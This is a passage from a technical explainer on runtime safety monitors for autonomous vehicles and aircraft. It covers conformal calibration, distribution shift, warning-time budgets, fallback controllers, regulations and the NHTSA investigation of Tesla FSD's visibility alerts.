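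Rounding matters when there are so few calibration runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes the plain quantile of its calibration scores, without the "+ 1" correction, and so calls its error level approximate. With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the plain quantile is the 19th score, which a new run's score exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected version uses the 20th score, which lowers that probability to 4.8%.

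### Calibrating a forecast

A forecasting monitor needs to know how far its predicted margin may be from the true one. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, obtain this figure by conformal prediction. For each calibration run, they calculate how much the forecast overestimated the margin ρ:

> R = predicted ρ − actual ρ

The monitor's allowance for forecast error, C, is calculated from n earlier forecasts. Each forecast's error is the predicted safety margin minus the actual one. The errors are sorted from smallest to largest, and C is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next forecast overestimates the margin by more than C with probability at most δ. The monitor stays silent only if the predicted margin exceeds C.

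One test used a simulated F-16 fighter jet that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. A neural network was trained on 1,520 runs to predict the altitude, and another 5,680 runs were used for calibration. With δ = 5%, C was the 5,397th smallest error. The forecast error was at most C in 96 of 100 test runs, and no run with a predicted margin above C broke the altitude rule. The second result doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would achieve it too.

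Lindemann and colleagues also tried limiting the error of each predicted state separately. This method can identify which part of a complicated rule is in danger of being broken, but it has to divide the 5% among 200 steps, leaving 0.025% for each. That requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for limiting the error of the margin as a whole. For a simulated car with only 200 calibration runs, they limited the error of the whole margin instead.

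Their limit allows a monitor to miss violations in up to 5% of all runs, whereas that of Luo and colleagues allows it to miss violations in up to 5% of the runs that end in one. If only 1% of runs end in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the first limit. That limit also applies to a single check, which in the F-16 experiment took place at step 230. A monitor that repeats the check at every step has many more chances to be wrong.

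*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that combines a forecast with a limit on missed violations. It is for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. In simulation, the pilot pushed the rudder one way and then the other, and a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g or more counted as a violation. The monitor predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compared this prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples.

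Feldman and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 50 unsafe runs, so the strictest limit they could set on the miss rate was 1/51, or about 2%. They repeated the calibration with ten datasets and tested on 500 trajectories, and the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Their method raised fewer false alarms on safe flights than every alternative except one, which compared the predicted acceleration directly with the known acceleration limit. Their more elaborate score is therefore worth using only when the safety rule is too complex to check in flight.

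### Combining confidence in the assumptions of a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove at the design stage that a system is safe, provided that certain assumptions hold. The monitor's task is then to estimate whether they still do. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof relies on six assumptions:

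- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- A4: so are the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline.
- A5: the detector overlooks no obstacle.
- A6: it reports no obstacle that is not there.

Requiring all six at once would be needlessly strict. When the detector reports nothing, A3 and A6 are irrelevant, and when it reports an obstacle, A5 is. The proof therefore applies under these conditions:

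> nothing detected: A1 and A2 and A4 and A5
>
> obstacle detected: A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A6

The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.

In a later paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, the same group (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) builds a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, then multiplies the estimates. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a probability of 0.72 that the proof applies. The vehicle may stay safe even if an assumption fails, so this figure should be a lower limit on the probability of safety.

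Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and murky water could break several at once. Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating the assumptions as independent is cautious unless they share a cause of failure. That is right for redundant sensors and voting monitors, which help less when they fail together. But when a proof needs two assumptions to both hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product too cautious. If each holds with probability 0.9, the product is 0.81, but if they always fail together, the probability that both hold is 0.9.

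The individual estimates also contain errors. For two assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the average gap between the combined confidence and the real frequency with which both hold. If e₁ and e₂ are the largest errors of the two monitors, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of their outputs, the limit is normally:

> s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With errors of 5 percentage points and standard deviations of 0.2, the limit is about 14 points. The limit on overconfidence is much weaker, at 25 points even for two perfectly calibrated monitors. This is because a product of 0.5 guarantees only that each confidence is at least 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

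In 194 simulated runs, an underwater vehicle had to stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline while a fin sometimes jammed. Ruchkin and colleagues measured how often a monitor's confidence was higher at a safe moment than at an unsafe one, which would happen half the time by chance. Multiplying the confidences of two monitors gave 82%, compared with 80% and 66% for the monitors separately. The combined confidence differed from the actual frequency of safety by 11 percentage points on average. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious eliminated overconfidence but increased the average gap to 31 points. In a second simulation, of a car too weak to climb a hill without a run-up, the same tuning hardly reduced overconfidence. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final decision about safety, which seems right given how imprecise the confidences are.

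### When future runs differ from the recorded ones

The proof's assumption monitors are calibrated on recorded runs, although the proof does not depend on those runs. The monitors therefore rely on the same premise as PAC and conformal guarantees, that future runs come from the same source as the recorded ones. This premise can fail in several ways.

Feldman and colleagues assume that the real aircraft is one more draw from their distribution of simulated ones, but the simulator may be wrong. Their 500 test trajectories also came from the simulator, so the test checked the calibration but not this assumption. If simulated skids always begin with several wheel slips but real black ice causes only one, the recorded scores will be high, and so the threshold will be too. The monitor may then miss most real slides despite its 5% limit.

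The limit on missed violations can fail if developers collected the violations deliberately, because the collection may not match what occurs in operation. For example, a search algorithm might find 99 violations for the taxiing aircraft, 95 of them where another runway crosses. Suppose the monitor scores those 95 above 0.8 and the other four below 0.5. With k = 5, the threshold is the lowest score among the 95 crossing violations, so the monitor misses all violations of the other kind. If that kind makes up half of the violations at a real airport, the monitor misses at least half of all violations there, ten times the supposed limit of 5%.

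The calibration data can contain more violations than would occur naturally, as long as the mix of violations stays the same. Luo and colleagues point out that their threshold depends only on the unsafe examples, and removing safe ones from their driving data did not change the limit. Counterexamples from the refinement loop change the mix because the loop selects cases the monitor got wrong, so calibration, like the conformance test, needs separate runs.

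The monitor's interventions also change the data. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.6 and braking after an alarm always prevents the violation. The only violations left to record are then those with scores below 0.6. Recalibrating on those violations lowers the threshold, and each further round lowers it again, until the monitor raises alarms constantly. Drivers may also come to rely on the warnings and take more risks. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on behaviour to future work.

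New conditions are the most serious problem for a guarantee, because they are a main reason for having a monitor. A 5% limit on missed violations is an average over all conditions, so if 5% of violations happen in snow, a monitor can miss all of them and still meet the limit. If nobody recorded any snow, the limit does not cover snow at all. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that its guarantee also does not strictly hold after slower changes, such as hardware wear, sensor drift and different operators.

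### What the repairs must assume

If the developers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can weight each recorded run to reflect how common its conditions now are. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) cites such methods as one response to changed conditions. These methods require that the new proportions are known, that runs under the same conditions still behave as before, and that the recordings contain enough runs under each set of conditions. The taxiing example does not meet the last requirement. Each of the four unusual runs would have to represent an eighth of all future violations, which is too coarse for a limit of 5%.

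Another approach is to allow for any change up to a certain size. If changed conditions can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a developer who wants a limit of 5% can calibrate for 2%, which means k = 2 with 99 violations. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Lindemann and colleagues, addresses changed conditions. The size of any such allowance is hard to choose because nobody can measure the change without data from the new conditions.

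*When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that one observable quantity, such as traffic density, captures how the environment has changed. A generative model learns how behaviour varies with that quantity, and the system uses the model's synthetic data for the currently observed density to calibrate. The method kept a simulated vehicle's planned path safe under several kinds of change, but it would not help if drivers began to behave differently at the same density.

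*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses changes that the system itself causes. It compares the scores before and after an update to the robots' control policies, under the same random events, and widens the safety margin to cover the difference. The method requires a reliable limit on how much an update can change a score, which is easier to find for a known control algorithm than for a driver's reaction to warnings.

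Adaptive conformal inference corrects the warning threshold during operation, without needing a description of how conditions have changed. In a simple version with a target of 5%, each missed violation lowers the threshold 19 times as much as each caught one raises it, so the two balance when 5% are missed. According to *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference*, such updates maintain the intended error rate in the long run even when conditions change. But the updates require feedback on whether the monitor was wrong. The method suits forecasts, which the car can compare with its measured position a moment later, as long as no fallback has taken over. It is poorly suited to catching exits from the safe region, because the threshold drops only after a missed violation, and a long-run average permits a series of misses just after the weather turns.

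Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new data when conditions change, since their method needs only about 50 unsafe examples. This is practical in a simulator that reproduces the new conditions, but on the road it would mean waiting for about 50 dangerous situations. Developers could also calibrate separately for each kind of weather, so that failures in snow are not averaged with good results in sunshine, but each kind would then need its own unsafe examples. With fewer than 19 from snow, no threshold taken from the recorded scores can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% there, and the cautious choice is to raise an alarm whenever it snows.

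## Does the warning come early enough to act on?

When a car is driving in snow, an alarm helps only if the car still has room to slow down. For the warning to prevent an accident, a sensor must take a reading, the monitor must process it, a backup program or a person must take control, and the car must complete its manoeuvre. The shortest useful prediction horizon is the total time these steps take.

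A car that travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 30 / 6 = 5 seconds to stop, and covers 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres in that time. The table adds plausible delays before the braking starts, including 5 seconds for a human driver to take over.

| | Automatic braking | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Taking and processing the reading | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
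| Deciding | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Handing over | 0.3 s | 5.0 s |
| Braking to a stop | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| **Total time** | **5.5 s** | **10.2 s** |
| **Total distance** | **90 m** | **231 m** |

If v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and Δt the time between readings, the horizon d must satisfy:

> d ≥ (t_sense + t_decide + t_handover + v/a) / Δt

With ten readings a second, that is 55 steps for automatic braking and 102 for a human driver.

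The horizon does not include the time the monitor spends collecting evidence. If the monitor needs ten foggy readings before it raises an alarm, the fog must appear in the readings at least 6.5 seconds ahead for automatic braking, or 11.2 seconds ahead for a human.

These totals assume that the violation happens at a fixed time, such as when another driver pulls out. If the danger is at a fixed place, such as ice on a bend, braking also delays the car's arrival. A car that keeps its speed covers 90 metres in 3 seconds, so a horizon of 30 steps is enough for automatic braking, and 77 steps are enough for a human. A monitor that must handle both kinds of danger needs the longer horizon calculated for a fixed time.

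A late alarm can still reduce the harm. If the car starts to brake 50 metres before an obstacle, it hits at about 17 metres per second, with a third of its original kinetic energy. One second of warning was always enough in Cluitmans's simulations, but it would slow this car only to 24 metres per second. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 10 seconds and 150 metres.

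Engineers can also reduce the warning a car needs by lowering its speed. Suppose fog hides everything more than 50 metres ahead. With automatic braking and the delays above, the car can travel at up to about 78 km/h and still stop within that distance. If it relies on a human who takes 5 seconds to respond, the limit drops to about 30 km/h. A sensible fallback in fog would therefore slow the car first and then ask the driver to take over.

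### Switching to a safe controller and back

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to connect a monitor to a fallback. As Torfah and colleagues describe it, it has two controllers and a decision module that chooses between them. The advanced controller, which may contain a neural network, runs the system in normal operation. The safe controller is the fallback, certified to keep the system within its safety rule. For TaxiNet, the safe controller could stop the aircraft or ask a human to take over.

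The decision module has to be able to switch controllers at any moment, without waiting for either to finish. It should also use the advanced controller as much as safety allows.

SOTER, a programming framework for mobile robots, implements this design. A programmer combines the two controllers and the decision module into one unit with specified timing. The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and switches to the safe controller if any action by the advanced controller could take the robot out of the safe region within the next two intervals. The check covers two intervals because one may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller's command takes effect.

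A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop, so the safe region at that speed begins 75 metres from the obstacle. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. In two intervals, the car could travel 6 metres and reach 30.6 metres per second, at which speed it would need 78 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 84 metres away.

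Switching back to the advanced controller is safe only from a smaller region, where the car could still stop even if that controller behaved as badly as possible for two intervals. If the module used the same boundary in both directions, the car might change controllers every few tenths of a second. An engineer can prevent this by requiring a wider margin for switching back, such as 120 metres at the same speed.

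This reasoning depends on the decision module knowing the distance and speed. If the module relies on a learned monitor instead, the absence of a warning means only that the readings no longer resemble those that preceded violations. The vehicle may still be near the edge of the lane or pointing the wrong way. Before returning control to the network, the decision module should also check that the vehicle is back in a position from which the fallback could rescue it again.

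In the taxiing experiment, the monitor gave control back to TaxiNet as soon as the aircraft left the skid marks. That worked with a simulated pilot who could take over instantly. If a real pilot needed 5 seconds to take over and the skid marks appeared and disappeared every 3 seconds, the result would be a series of unfinished handovers. In that case, the safe controller should keep control until conditions have been good for some time.

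The monitor also has more chances to miss an exit if the system often returns to conditions that lead to one. If the monitor misses 5% of exits and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of ten exits is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Keeping a way out at every step

A safe controller cannot keep a car from hitting an obstacle that is already too close. To avoid such situations, the controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) restricts the system even before any alarm, allowing only actions that leave a workable fallback if the perception network fails at the next step.

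The method builds on model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the vehicle to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. Sinha and colleagues add three ingredients:

- A tolerance specifies how large the perception network's errors may be in normal operation.
- The fallback measurements are readings that remain accurate when the network fails, such as an aircraft's speed from sensors in its wheels.
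- The recovery set contains states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely using only the fallback measurements. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, because it no longer needs to detect obstacles.

At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It plans a normal route and a fallback route together.
2. It checks the fallback route against every disturbance, such as wind, and every perception error within the tolerance. The route must obey the safety rule throughout and end in the recovery set, and the vehicle must be able to follow it using only the fallback measurements.
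3. It requires both routes to start with the same action, and carries out that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller ignores the network and follows the rest of the saved fallback route. Otherwise, it plans again.

The shared first action makes an alarm usable. When the alarm comes, the vehicle has already completed the first step of the fallback route, so it can still follow the rest. The controller also planned that route while the network's estimate was within the tolerance, so it does not have to plan an escape using a faulty estimate.

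Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle never breaks the safety rule if a plan exists at the start and the monitor raises its alarm no later than the first step at which the network's error exceeds the tolerance. The monitor therefore only has to detect a perception failure immediately. It doesn't need to predict a violation several seconds ahead, because the planner has already reserved the time and space for the fallback.

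A rough calculation for a taxiing aircraft shows how much room the planner has to reserve for stopping. In the simulated test, the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the tolerance for error was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. Suppose the network places the aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the aircraft needs 30 metres to stop. With a heading error of 7 degrees, it would drift about 3.7 metres while braking. Adding the position error gives about 5 metres, which is within the limit, so the fallback works. If the aircraft needed 40 metres to stop, the total would be about 6.2 metres, which exceeds the limit, so the controller would have to slow the aircraft in advance.

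#### Tests with a drone and an aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone that flies in a vertical plane. In normal operation, its vision system located it to within a box 10 centimetres wide. After a failure, the estimated position was random, but the drone could still measure its orientation and velocity. Its monitor detected failures perfectly, so these simulations tested the planner, not the monitor.

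In one simulation, the drone tried to land. Its fallback was to fly up into open space, so the controller always kept enough height to abort the landing. With a standard MPC controller that assumed the vision system would keep working, the drone crashed after the vision system failed.

In the other example, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. One controller slowed down and kept a landing site available on the near side, and crossed only after finding a route that let it land on the far side. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the vision system failed, and had to crash-land on the road. The monitor's alarm was perfect in this example, but no safe action was left by then.

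The aircraft test used a realistic monitor, with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder as its alarm score. Sinha and colleagues trained a perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it in several kinds of weather in the X-Plane flight simulator. In 20 runs where rain began after 20 seconds, the network's errors grew immediately and the aircraft left the runway every time. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

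To set the alarm threshold, they adapted the conformal method of Luo and colleagues. They recorded 100 runs and, for each run in which the network failed, took the alarm score from the first step where its error exceeded the tolerance. Using one score per run keeps the scores independent. If m runs contain a failure and the engineer chooses a risk level δ, the limit is:

> P(no alarm by the first failure) ≤ δ + 1/(m + 1) + shift

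The last term measures how much the failures in operation differ from those in the recorded runs. It is zero if the environments in both come from the same source and the developers record the runs with the same controller they use in operation, using the true position to trigger the fallback at the right moment.

In 900 new runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit at every risk level tested. The monitor almost never stopped the aircraft when the network had not failed, even with the limit at 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in an aircraft failure.

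The remaining stops, up to one in five, prevented no violation. Sinha and colleagues do not count these as false alarms if the network's error exceeded the tolerance. A larger tolerance would make stops rarer, but the controller's fallback routes would have to allow for larger errors, so it would have to drive more cautiously all the time.

The method can treat the perception network as a black box, but it needs a model of how the vehicle moves, and it replaces or modifies the controller. It would therefore be hard to apply to a complete driving system that an engineer can only observe from outside. Sinha and colleagues leave a way to return to normal operation after an alarm to future work, because it would need a more complex statistical analysis.

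### When the fallback needs the failed sensor

The proof assumes that the fallback always receives accurate measurements. This is reasonable for wheel speed during a simple stop, but many fallbacks need more information. Suppose a car's fallback is a verified lane-following program that uses the same camera as the neural network. In thick fog, neither can find the lane markings. The verification shows that the fallback steers correctly when it receives the correct lane position, which the camera can no longer supply.

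Braking without the camera works for a short time. A car that stops from 30 metres per second in 75 metres drifts 1.3 metres if its heading is off by 1 degree. If its heading is off by 2 degrees, it drifts 2.6 metres, just over the lane keeper's 2.5-metre limit. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, driving straight for 75 metres would take it 2.8 metres off course. The car therefore needs a saved fallback route, based on the last reliable images, that includes the shape of the road.

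Such a route does not stay accurate long enough for a slow handover. If the car kept its speed for 10 seconds while it waited for the driver, a 1-degree heading error would make it drift more than 5 metres. When the camera fails completely, the car has to brake at once or steer using another sensor. Sinha and colleagues note that earlier designs often assumed the fallback was always safe, for example because a human would take over. But a driver looks through the same fog as the camera and may need several seconds to work out where the lane goes.

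### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive by themselves on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control. It must then issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, early enough for a safe handover.

For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver before it begins this stop, known as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and should then brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At a constant 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres during the wait. Braking at that limit then takes another 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres, so the system must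 issue the demand at least 17.5 seconds and 412.5 metres ahead.

A map can give that much notice of a motorway exit, but not of fog. For unplanned events such as fog, the regulation requires the system to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects the event, but sets no minimum warning time before the event. The system must also have a strategy, such as slowing down, for conditions that shorten the range of its sensors. After a severe failure, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation therefore requires the system to detect unplanned events but not to predict them, which is safe only if the car can keep driving or stop safely after the fog has arrived.

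In its non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the aviation regulator EASA asks developers to build systems that can monitor whether their inputs are within the specified operational design domain. Checking only the current inputs would satisfy this wording, so developers still have to calculate how early a pilot needs the warning.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), warns drivers too late when its cameras cannot see properly. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times and take over when needed. Its "degradation detection" system is a runtime monitor for the cameras.

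NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of the investigation, which began in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it then upgraded the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. The document opening that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) gives an estimate of 3,203,754 vehicles under investigation, up from 2,410,002.

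According to the summary, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced degradation detection through a software update. On 27 June 2024, it reported a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023, and the next day it began work on an improved version of the degradation monitor. By Tesla's own analysis, the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released this version or which vehicles had received it.

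In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where FSD did not recognise the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, according to NHTSA, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

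These are the agency's observations about particular crashes. It has not concluded that the software has a safety defect, and it calls the suspected failure an "alleged defect" in its documents. The crashes also cannot show how often the monitor fails, because the summary does not count the times the monitor warned a driver early enough. The number of failures is uncertain too. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

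The next document asks for almost every entry in a time budget. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, requests the time between:

- an obstruction to visibility coming into view and the system recognising it;
- recognition and the decision to keep driving or disengage;
- first detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and disengagement.

It also asks what the car does at or before disengagement, such as braking, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. For each crash, Tesla has to give the speed at impact and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash.

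These figures would show how much of the warning time each step uses. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 150 metres from a dust cloud when the cloud comes into view, so it will reach the dust in 5 seconds. If the system takes 2 seconds to recognise the dust and 1 second to alert the driver, 2 seconds remain, but the driver needs 5 to take over. Alerting the driver a second earlier would help, but it would still leave only 3 seconds, so the car would also have to slow down by itself.

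In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asks in the letter why Tesla made these changes, and whether it tested how they affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A driver who is watching the road may take longer to notice a silent message on a screen, and the handover time should include that delay.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. For two versions of the monitor, the agency requests the alarm thresholds and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and cases where it correctly gave no alarm. The agency could use these figures to check whether Tesla's changes to make alerts less frequent also made the monitor miss dangerous situations more often, though the request is not evidence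 that they did.

In the letter, NHTSA also quotes a Tesla post that says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. A driver who believes the post has less reason to prepare to take over when visibility drops. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. The article reports that on 13 October a Tesla entered a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part.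 If his account is correct, the 5 seconds allowed for a handover in the budget above would have been too short, because that figure is for a driver who is awake.
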